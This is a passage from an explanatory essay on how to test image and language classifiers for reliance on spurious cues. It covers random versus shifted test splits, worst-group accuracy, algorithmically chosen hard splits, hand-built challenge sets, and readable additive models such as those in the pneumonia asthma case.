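This view depends on assuming that one number can measure a classifier's skill, so that the same images are hard for all classifiers. Shortcuts violate this assumption because they make difficulty depend on which features a model uses. For example, a cow on sand is hard for a model that relies on the ground but easy for one that relies on the animal.

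Miller and colleagues make a similar point with a theory in which the examples of each class form a cloud in a high-dimensional space, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction is almost at right angles to the one a given linear model uses to separate the classes, so the shift does little to favour one model over another. They note that the linear relationship can fail if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. Losing a cue seems to me to fall between a random shift and an adversarial one, because nobody aims it at a particular model, but it hurts exactly those models that learned to use the cue.

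### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues themselves report exceptions. Camelyon17 is a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, and its shifted data come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit between ordinary and shifted accuracy ($R^2 = 0.44$), though noise with the same statistical structure as the images gave a good one (0.93).

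Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets where higher ordinary accuracy goes with lower accuracy on shifted data, so choosing the best model for shifted data means accepting somewhat lower ordinary accuracy. They point out that researchers who pick models by ordinary accuracy will never see these cases, because they discard the relevant models before testing them on shifted data.

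Even when ordinary accuracy closely tracks accuracy on shifted data across many models, it may not show which of two similar models will do better after the shift. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, and almost any sensible test will separate good models from bad ones over such a wide range, but developers usually choose between models that are nearly tied. The 50 copies of one classifier that D'Amour and colleagues trained had almost identical ordinary accuracy but differed by several points on pixelated images. Despite those differences, all 50 could lie close to a line relating the two accuracies across hundreds of weaker and stronger models. Among the top ImageNet models, the first dropped to third place on the new images and the fourth rose to first.

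The line also shows only how accurate models are relative to each other. A hospital deciding whether to use a model at all needs to know whether it will be right often enough, and ranking first doesn't settle that. A more accurate model also doesn't necessarily make it easier to flag unfamiliar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that detection of unfamiliar inputs improved as ordinary accuracy rose to about 76%, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

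### Cheap, repeatable and hard to bend

Random splits also have practical advantages. They need no new data, whereas outside data are often scarce, as they were in the pneumonia study. Anyone with the dataset can repeat a random split. Because chance picks the test examples, it is also hard to rig the split in a model's favour without redrawing it until the result looks good.

A fixed split lacks some of this protection, since a whole field may tune its systems to the same test examples for years. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, checked this with part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers had long compared taggers on one fixed split of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Gorman and Bedrick reran six taggers on that split and got the published ranking, with every difference statistically significant. They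 then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits of the same articles.

Most of the ranking stayed the same across the 20 splits, and the newest tagger beat the runner-up in all of them. But the Stanford tagger, which had beaten LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22% on the fixed split, was significantly better in only one of the 20. On a version of the articles with more consistent labels, it was significantly better in none and scored lower in 14. A follow-up paper, *Is the Best Better?* (Szymański and Gorman, 2020), used 200 measurements per tagger on each dataset and estimated an 82% probability that the Stanford tagger and LAPOS are equally good for practical purposes.

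So random splits can show that a published improvement depended on one particular test set, but they don't test for distribution shift, because every split draws on the same newspaper articles. Accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits. Gorman and Bedrick suggest this is because they shuffled individual sentences, which put sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets. In the fixed split, for instance, the word "asbestos" appears fifteen times in one training article and once in the test set. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied that random splits, like fixed ones, make systems look better than they are.

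### Pooling unlike examples

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the finding that models with higher ordinary test accuracy also do better on shifted data. It argues that shifted test sets mix different kinds of examples, and that this pattern can hold for the whole set even when models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on a large part of it.

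Suppose model B has higher ordinary test accuracy than model A. On 70% of the new data, A scores 75% and B scores 73%. On the other 30%, A scores 60% and B scores 80%. Overall, A scores 70.5% and B scores 75.1%, so the model with higher ordinary accuracy is also more accurate on the new data as a whole, even though it is less accurate on the larger portion.

To look for such subsets, Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect:

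1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the original data and measure each one's accuracy on a held-out, in-distribution test set.
2. Run every model on every shifted example and record which answers are right.
3. Fix a subset size. Give each shifted example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight near the chosen size.
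4. Use 60% of the models to choose the examples and 20% to tune the procedure, then measure the correlation on the remaining 20%.
5. Repeat for other sizes.

The fourth step matters because a search over so many examples could always find some on which a given set of models happens to do badly. A reversal that also appears in models the search never used can't be explained that way.

Salaudeen and colleagues applied the method to six public collections, treating two hospitals in the tumour data separately. They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. For each task, the table gives the largest subset they list as a reversal. The last column uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

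| Task | Shifted examples | Correlation, all | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
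| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wild animals | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Random subsets of the same sizes kept strong positive correlations. Small subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong mostly gave correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when the models used for the search had a different kind of architecture from those used for the final measurement.

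The chest X-rays are the strongest case. The researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections to distinguish normal X-rays from those with any abnormality, and used a fifth collection, from a single institution, as the shifted data. For a subset of 50,000 X-rays, 70% of the total, the correlation was −0.83. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest compartment. A hospital that switched to the model with the higher average might therefore serve these patients worse, and could not tell this from the average.

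The results for sketches and for hospital 5 are much weaker. The rank correlation is positive in both subsets, so the reversal probably depends on a minority of models with extreme scores, although Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. A smaller subset of 15,000 images from hospital 5 does reverse on both measures. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the university's account of the work, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data, but a correlation of −0.3 shows only that better models tend to do somewhat worse on those examples.

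### Would anyone meet these subsets?

Defenders of ordinary accuracy can reasonably reply that OODSelect picks examples using the correct labels and which models got them wrong, and no hospital receives patients selected that way. The method is close to the adversary in the theory of Miller and colleagues, who knows the models and picks a shift that breaks the linear trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy. A hospital that treats everyone who arrives cares about all 71,433 X-rays, and the models with higher ordinary accuracy did do better on that full set.

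The strength of this reply depends on whether the subsets match groups that people could recognise. The match is loose for the X-rays. One category of pleural conditions made up 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the whole, and the two also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. A clinic that specialised in pleural disease would still see patients from both inside and outside the subset. The animal photographs are a bigger problem for defenders of this view. The examples that OODSelect left out tended to look like the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the picture in daylight, while the selected ones included half-hidden animals and infrared shots. A biologist who studies animals at night would see images like the selected ones all the time.

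Another possible reply is that the reversals need not come from spurious patterns. A model that calls more comments toxic will catch more of the toxic ones and wrongly flag more of the harmless ones, so a subset made up mostly of harmless comments could show a reversal even without a spurious cue. Salaudeen and colleagues can largely rule this out for the X-rays, because normal images made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set. But they didn't identify the cue behind most of the reversals. They asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the answers were inconsistent, and one suggested that the everyday photographs were X-rays.

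It is probably fair to conclude that the line "can be" an artefact of pooling, as Salaudeen and colleagues write in the abstract published in the conference proceedings. In another version of the paper, they write that it "often" is. The line is still mostly reliable for choosing a model by its average performance on a broad mix of new data, but it gives much less assurance about any particular group within that mix.

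### Pretrained and language models

Most developers now start from a model that someone else has trained on a very large collection, so it is often unclear what counts as in-distribution. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet and then training further on the task moved models along the usual line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but put them on a different line for the wildlife photographs.

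Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them on the tasks. On the subsets where the other models showed a reversal, the correlations were between 0.62 and 1.00. Defenders could infer that the problem fades with broader training, but the researchers warn against that reading because these models may have seen both the original and the shifted images in training, or neither.

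*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for large vision-language models, gives a reason for caution about relying on ordinary test accuracy. The models' pattern of failures on hard but ordinary photographs had correlations above 0.9 between samples, but a correlation of −0.65 with their pattern on out-of-distribution images. This is hard to explain if each model has a single skill level and out-of-distribution images are simply harder.

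*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) studied two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 128 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on data from the same collection and from seven others. During training, they predicted the model's score on each of the other collections from its score on the original one, and checked whether a model that beat the prediction on one collection also beat it on another. They found no consistent pattern, since performance relative to prediction on the same two collections could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another.

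This partly supports the defenders of ordinary test accuracy, because a single shifted test would not be a reliable guide to other shifts if it replaced the random split. But the raw scores also include a clear case in which the ranking from the ordinary test fails on shifted tests. After training on one of the collections, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% on the ordinary test and the smallest OLMo2 model scored 90.6%. The OPT model did better on three of the seven shifted tests and worse on the other four. On one of those four, which uses pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, it scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, while the OLMo2 model scored 64.6%.

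## The view that models should be tested on deliberately different data

A random split can give a misleading score when both halves contain the same cue. On this view, the obvious remedy is to test the model on data where the cue is missing or points to the wrong answer, and nobody has to understand what the model learned. If the cow-and-camel model fails when the ground no longer matches the animal, the developer knows not to use it in such places. The test also gives a score that other people can check, which is harder to dispute than one person's reading of a heatmap.

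Ways to get such a test set range from rearranging data the developer already has, which takes the least work, to collecting new data from somewhere else, which takes the most.

### Splitting by source, time or site

If the records show where each example came from, a developer can keep whole hospitals, cameras or years out of the training data and use them for testing. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built ten such tests for *WILDS* with help from specialists in each field. Five are listed below, along with a standard model's accuracy with and without the shift.

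| Task | Shifted test data | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | a new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Genetic changes in cell images | new experimental batches | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Wheat heads in photographs | fields in new places | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Land use in satellite images | later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Code completion | new code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

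It is hard to tell how much of such a drop the shift causes. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder to count, so a model might do worse on North American fields than on European ones even if it had trained on North American data. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to compare two models on the same shifted test data, one trained only on data from the old places and one trained on data that included some examples from the new place. The figures for cells, wheat and satellite images come from this comparison, but the tumour figures don't, so part of that 23-point drop might come from harder images at the new hospital. The shifted tumour score also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

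Koh and colleagues picked datasets with large performance drops, so the table can't show how often real shifts hurt performance. They also found real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including driving scenes from different locations and Yelp reviews by different users. A model that passes a shifted test may have learned no shortcut, or it may have learned one that still works on the shifted data.

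The age of the training data can matter even when the source stays the same. Søgaard and colleagues tested headline-writing programs on news articles from 2004, scoring each headline by how many two-word sequences it shared with the real one. A program trained on articles from 1999–2003 scored 0.208 and one trained on articles from 1994–1998 scored 0.161, while copying the article's first sentence scored 0.110. Moving the training data back five years removed about half of the program's advantage over copying. Part of the drop came from spelling, because "US" had largely replaced "U.S." in the newer headlines.

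### Worst-group accuracy

If the data record a suspected cue, a developer can also score each combination of label and cue separately. Suppose a cow-and-camel model gets these results on 1,000 random test photographs:

| Group | Photographs | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 15 | 60.0% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 465 | 97.9% |
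| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96.0% |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, which here is 40%. Its main attraction is that it gives a floor. If the model's accuracy in group $g$ is $a_g$, and the group makes up a share $q_g$ of the new data, then

$$\text{accuracy on the new data} = \sum_g q_g a_g \;\ge\; \min_g a_g$$

As long as the photographs within each group look the same as before, the model's accuracy can't fall below 40%, however the mix of animals and grounds changes. In a place where all four groups are equally common, accuracy would be 74.2%.

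The floor is hard to measure on a random split because the groups that matter are small. With 25 cows on sand, the standard error of the 40% is about 10 points. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, avoided this problem by making the Waterbirds images themselves, pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the land birds were on land, which left 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. In the test images, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

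A standard network got 97.3% of test images right on average, with the groups weighted as in the training data, but only 60.0% in its worst group. It got 100% in every group on the training images because it had memorised the exceptions, so checking each group's training accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

Once someone has identified the cue, better training can remove much of the problem. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used an image generator to give each training bird several new backgrounds, and trained a network to represent these versions of a bird similarly. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for standard training. The guess about the cue doesn't have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in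 photographs of celebrities, where the cue is gender. When they trained it using information about lipstick instead of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and 37.8% with ordinary training.

Most models are not corrected for a particular cue in this way, and their worst-group accuracies vary widely. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that classify pictures by matching them to captions. One of their tests uses pictures of city and country cars, each pasted onto a city or country background beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. Two models with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on the cars. Across all 194 models, the rank correlation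 between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy was 0.68 for the celebrity photographs, which have one cue, and 0.27 for the cars, which have two.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose a model by its ordinary accuracy, though pasted cars are not much like the pictures these models are usually used on. Choosing a larger model didn't reliably help. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower in worst-group accuracy on the cars, where accuracy rose about as often as it fell.

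The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of cues. Two labels and two binary cues make eight groups, while two labels and ten binary cues make 2,048. Most datasets would have no examples in many of these groups.

### Splits that are biased on purpose

A developer who has no record of sources or cues can still split the data by something easy to measure, such as length. Søgaard and colleagues compared such splits with random ones on seven language tasks, then checked them all against new data.

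For the length split, they put roughly the longest 10% of sentences in the test set and trained on the rest. For what they call an adversarial or worst-case split, they tried to make the training and test sets as different as possible by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. Finding the most different split exactly would take too long, so they picked a sentence at random and used its nearest neighbours as the test set. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

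The new samples came from sources where a user would expect the system to work. For the part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, they were articles from the Xinhua news agency. For the emoji predictor, they were tweets from the day after the training data ended.

Most scores in the table below give the share of a baseline's errors that the system removes:

$$r = \frac{p_s - p_b}{1 - p_b}$$

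Here $p_s$ is the system's score and $p_b$ the baseline's. If guessing gets 50% and the system gets 90%, $r$ is 0.8. The last row instead gives the size of the system's error, so higher is worse.

| Task | Random split | Long sentences | Worst-case split | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
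| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline writing | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Rating translations (error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

The random split overestimated performance on all seven tasks. The length split did so on five, although every test sentence was longer than any training sentence, and the worst-case split did so on four. For detecting swapped words, all three splits missed most of the drop in performance.

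Still, the biased splits matched results on the new samples more closely overall than random splits did. The average squared difference was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length splits and 0.011 for worst-case splits. The swapped-words task accounts for more than half of each figure, but the order is the same without it. Søgaard and colleagues recommend testing on several independent new samples where possible, and on several biased splits otherwise.

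The choice of test can also change which system looks better. Removing one layer from the part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930. The gain is small, though the researchers found it statistically significant.

The comparison with new samples has the same weakness that Koh and colleagues describe for wheat. Xinhua articles might be harder to tag than *Wall Street Journal* articles for any system, even one trained on Xinhua. So the results show that splits of the old data poorly predict accuracy on new data, but they don't show that shortcuts cause the difference in accuracy.

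The worst-case split is also the worst only in terms of distance, and a test set can be far from the training data without breaking any pattern the model relies on. For emoji prediction and news classification, the long sentences were easier than random ones, perhaps because they contain more clues. *Splytters* gives a clearer example from a sentiment dataset, where one of its algorithms produced a training set averaging 7.2 words per sentence and a test set averaging 15.3. A classifier could distinguish the two sets almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995, yet the sentiment model did no worse than on a random split.

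### Letting an algorithm look for the hardest split

An algorithm designed more directly to cause failure might do better. One method in *Splytters* groups similar examples into clusters. It puts the examples with each cluster's most common label into the training set and starts the test set with the others. It then adds the nearest remaining examples to the test set until it is large enough. With cows and camels, the cows in a cluster of grassy photographs would go into the training set and the few camels into the test set, so the link between ground and animal would be even stronger in training than in the original data. On five text-classification datasets, this method lowered accuracy by 10.5 to 34.1 points compared with a random split. But no method produced the hardest split on every dataset, and the largest drop, 36.1 points, came from the algorithm that had no effect on the sentiment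 dataset.

Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, use a model's own mistakes to choose the split. Their method trains two networks. The Predictor learns the task, and the Splitter decides which examples go into training:

1. Divide the data at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a new Predictor on the training part, holding back a third of it to decide when to stop.
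3. Run the Predictor on the test part and record which examples it gets right.
4. Adjust the Splitter, which takes an example's input and label and outputs the probability of putting it in the training part. The adjustment raises this probability for examples like those the Predictor got right and lowers it for examples like those it got wrong.
5. Divide the data again with the adjusted Splitter and return to step 2. Stop when the gap in accuracy between the two parts no longer grows, which usually takes fewer than 50 rounds.

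There are useless ways to make a test part hard, such as leaving too little data to train on, or putting all the cows in one part and all the camels in the other. The Splitter therefore minimises a sum with two penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{gap}} + D\big(P(z)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(0.75)\big) + \sum_{k \in \{0,1\}} D\big(P(y \mid z = k)\,\|\,P(y)\big)$$

Here $z$ is 1 for examples in the training part and 0 for those in the test part, and $D$ measures how far one distribution is from another. $L_{\text{gap}}$ is small when the Splitter's choices match the Predictor's successes and failures, as in step 4. The second term keeps about 75% of the examples in the training part, and the third keeps the mix of labels similar in both parts.

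Bao and Barzilay applied the algorithm to MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A standard model built on BERT got 79.4% on a random split. On the split the algorithm found, the model got 93.6% on held-back examples from the training part and 27.8% on the test part.

With three labels, guessing is right about a third of the time, so 27.8% is worse than guessing. The Predictor must have learned something from the training part that led it to wrong answers in the test part. That could be a cue. But the Splitter has access to the labels, so it could also have put ambiguous examples with one label in the training part and similar ones with another label in the test part, or filled the test part with mislabelled examples.

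There is good evidence that the splits pick up cues. In MNLI, words such as "no" and "never" often appear in contradictions. The algorithm was not given this information, yet most pairs with such words in its training part were contradictions, while most in its test part were not. In Waterbirds, it strengthened the link between land birds and land backgrounds. Bao and Barzilay also trained new models to do well on both parts of each split, without specifying the cue. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.8% to 86.1% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 83.3% on the celebrity photographs. These gains would be hard to explain if the splits had only separated easy examples from hard ones.

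However, the algorithm finds mislabelled examples just as readily. When Bao and Barzilay gave random wrong labels to 10% or 20% of a set of handwritten digits, the Splitter put more than 99% of the mislabelled digits in the test part. They suggest using the method to detect labelling errors, and warn that a model forced to do well on such a test part would just memorise the errors.

A developer with an unfamiliar dataset gets a set of failures and has to work out what they have in common. Bao and Barzilay could recognise the negation words and the backgrounds because earlier research had already identified them. Users of OODSelect, which also searches for examples where models fail, face the same problem. The 27.8% figure also doesn't estimate accuracy in real use, since no user receives sentence pairs that an algorithm chose for their difficulty.

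### Examples made by hand

Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a cue can write examples where that cue gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI judge that one sentence implies another whenever the first contains all the words of the second. A model using this shortcut would correctly judge that "The nurse and the lawyer slept" implies "The lawyer slept", but would also wrongly judge that "The nurse thanked the lawyer" implies "The lawyer thanked the nurse".

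The MNLI training data contains 2,158 pairs that fit the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Those 261 are less than 0.1% of the data, so a model could get every such pair wrong and its score on a random split would hardly change.

McCoy and colleagues wrote templates for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, and used them to generate 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which contradict the shortcuts. To make the test fair, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each of the relevant grammatical patterns. They then tested four models that did well on the ordinary test. All four were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer, but when it gave the wrong one, most of their accuracies were below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

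A hand-made test can also show where a shortcut has exceptions. BERT got 39% of the pairs in which two people do something together to a third right, but 0% of the pairs that swapped the subject and the object. Adding examples like these to the training data made the failures less severe, which suggests that the models hadn't learned anything better because MNLI had too few examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

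The same approach still finds failures in models much stronger than BERT. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that five models that answer questions about pictures were right only about 2% of the time when counting the legs of animals shown with an extra leg.

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested nine widely used models in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They took real photographs of ordinary objects, removed one essential part from each, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, and asked the models whether the part was visible. The models were right 94–100% of the time on the 452 original photographs and 40–70% of the time on the edited copies, where five of the nine were below 50%. All nine missed the same 73 removals.

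The models' results on the originals show that they understood the question and could recognise the part when it was there. People got 98% of the edited copies right, but the researchers had redone any edit that fooled two of their three annotators, so the human score was high partly because of this screening. Several of the models tested are their makers' cheaper ones, and the makers' strongest models might do better.

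The most likely explanation is that the models rely on the rest of the object to judge whether a part is present. A bicycle almost always has a handlebar, so in ordinary photographs the frame and wheels are a very good cue for one. That cue fails in a safety inspection, which is meant to find missing parts. Even when Luo and colleagues added a report that a detector had not found the part, 44–85% of each model's initial errors remained.

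### Fresh data from another source

The most demanding option is to collect and label new examples from another place, as Zech and colleagues did with the X-rays from Indiana. The new data differ from the old in many ways at once, so they can reveal failures that nobody anticipated, but it is often unclear which difference caused a drop in performance.

Labelling is expensive, so tests on deliberately different data are often small, like the Indiana test and the expert check by Elangovan and colleagues. Data from a second source may also contain the same spurious cues as the first, as DeGrave and colleagues found with COVID-19 X-rays. A model that passes one such test may still fail another. Koh and colleagues cite models that cope well with blurred or noisy images but not with images from a different dataset. They also cite a training method that helped on a standard image collection but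 made models worse on satellite images.

A good score on a shifted test is evidence only that the model does not rely on the cues the test breaks, so whoever designs the test has to choose which cues to break. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of research on testing language systems, concludes that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the test. A hospital that plans to use a model on its own patients next year should probably hold out its most recent year of data. A company that sells the model to other hospitals should hold out whole hospitals. Neither test would reveal a cue that is the same in every year and every hospital in the data.

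### Cues that no split can expose

Bao and Barzilay describe a dataset in which every samoyed, a white breed of dog, is on grass and every polar bear is in snow. A model that identifies bears by their shape and one that identifies them by the snow give the same answer for every photograph. They therefore get the same score on any test set drawn from the dataset, whether the split is random, based on dates or chosen by an algorithm. Worst-group accuracy can't distinguish them either, because the two groups that would, bears on grass and samoyeds in snow, are empty.

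In DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset, an image's diagnosis could always be predicted from its source, and no way of dividing the images between training and test sets could have changed that.

A photograph of a polar bear on grass would show whether a model relies on snow to recognize the animal, but the developer has to think of looking for one. Someone who makes test examples by hand must first suspect the cue. Fresh data helps only if it comes from a source where the cue and the label no longer go together, and finding such a source is partly luck for someone who doesn't know what the cue is. There are very many possible cues, and some of those in earlier sections, such as the compression settings of an image file, would not occur to most people.

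A person who learns that a model recognises polar bears by the snow can see that this is a mistake even though the dataset has no photograph of a polar bear on grass, because they know that a bear on grass is still a bear. They also don't have to think of the snow in advance, only recognise that it is a bad reason when they see it. This is the main argument for showing people the patterns a model has learned, and it applies most strongly to cues that no rearrangement of the data can reveal.

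## The view that people who can read a model's patterns catch what tests miss

People who know something the data leave out can reject a rule that fits every collected example, even if the model is better at the task. A doctor who can't estimate a patient's risk of death to within ten percentage points may still know that one of the patterns a model uses to predict it is misleading. To recognize this, the doctor needs relevant knowledge and an accurate account of the patterns the model uses. Researchers on a hospital project in the 1990s had both, and their experience is now a well-known argument for this view.

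### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. But the researchers considered the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

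Their reason came from another system, which was less accurate than the networks but learned rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

This was true of the patients in the data. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the model was meant to help decide who needed to be in hospital. A doctor who followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home, where their risk is much higher.

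A test on deliberately different data would probably have missed this error. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die when they go to intensive care and 25% die when they stay at home. A model that predicts 5% is right about patients in a random split, next year's patients, and patients in any other hospital that sends asthmatics to intensive care. The error would appear only in data on asthmatics who stayed at home, and a hospital could collect enough of that data only by withholding care from people who need it. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' treatment to get better training data is usually unethical. Using the model would itself cause a concept shift, because doctors would treat the same patient differently and the patient's chance of survival would change.

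The neural networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried more about patterns they hadn't found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the whole pattern was in one negative coefficient, which the researchers could change to zero or a positive number.

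### Additive models

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets to see whether a readable model could be as accurate as an opaque one. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. They used generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the values:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

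Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. The terms $f_{ij}$ are for pairs of features that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

The training method builds the curves from many small decision trees, then finds pairs of features that account for what the curves leave unexplained. For pneumonia, it added 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs to the 46 single-feature curves. The resulting 56 graphs are few enough for a doctor to look through.

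The left side of the formula is the log odds, and a doctor can follow a prediction by adding up numbers on that scale. A death rate of about one in ten puts the baseline at about −2.2. The age curve adds −0.27 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 for a patient of 86. If every other term is zero, the model predicts a risk of 7.8% for the younger patient and 13.6% for the older one. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more, and one point raises an average patient's risk from 10% to about 23%.

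Caruana and colleagues compared these models with others, including random forests and LogitBoost, which are opaque models that combine many decision trees. They tested the models on the pneumonia data and on a newer task, predicting which of almost 300,000 hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days of going home.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
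| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on the first task and practically tied for first on the second. The table doesn't include neural networks, but in the original project they beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would make them roughly as accurate as the additive model with pairs. So the common objection that readable models are less accurate is weak here. It is stronger for photographs, where nobody could learn anything from a separate curve for every pixel.

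### Editing what the model learned

The new model had learned the asthma pattern again. Caruana and colleagues say an expert can repair it by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall.

In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises against removing the asthma column before training. He recommends letting the model become as biased as it can and then editing it, probably because features overlap. If the model can't use asthma, the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease may take over part of its effect, where a doctor would find it harder to recognise.

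The model also contained suspect terms that the 1990s project had not noticed. It treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, and Caruana's talk adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, these patients get earlier care and more of it. These terms are better evidence for the value of reading a model than the asthma term, which everyone already knew to look for. But the suspected cause is still unconfirmed, and the researchers say they would edit the terms only if further investigation confirmed it.

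An edit like this should lower the model's score on a random split, because the asthmatics in the test set went to intensive care too. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish good edits from bad ones, and the expert has to decide based on how people will use the model. Caruana notes that the unedited model is the correct one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get, and asthma predicts a lower risk under that care.

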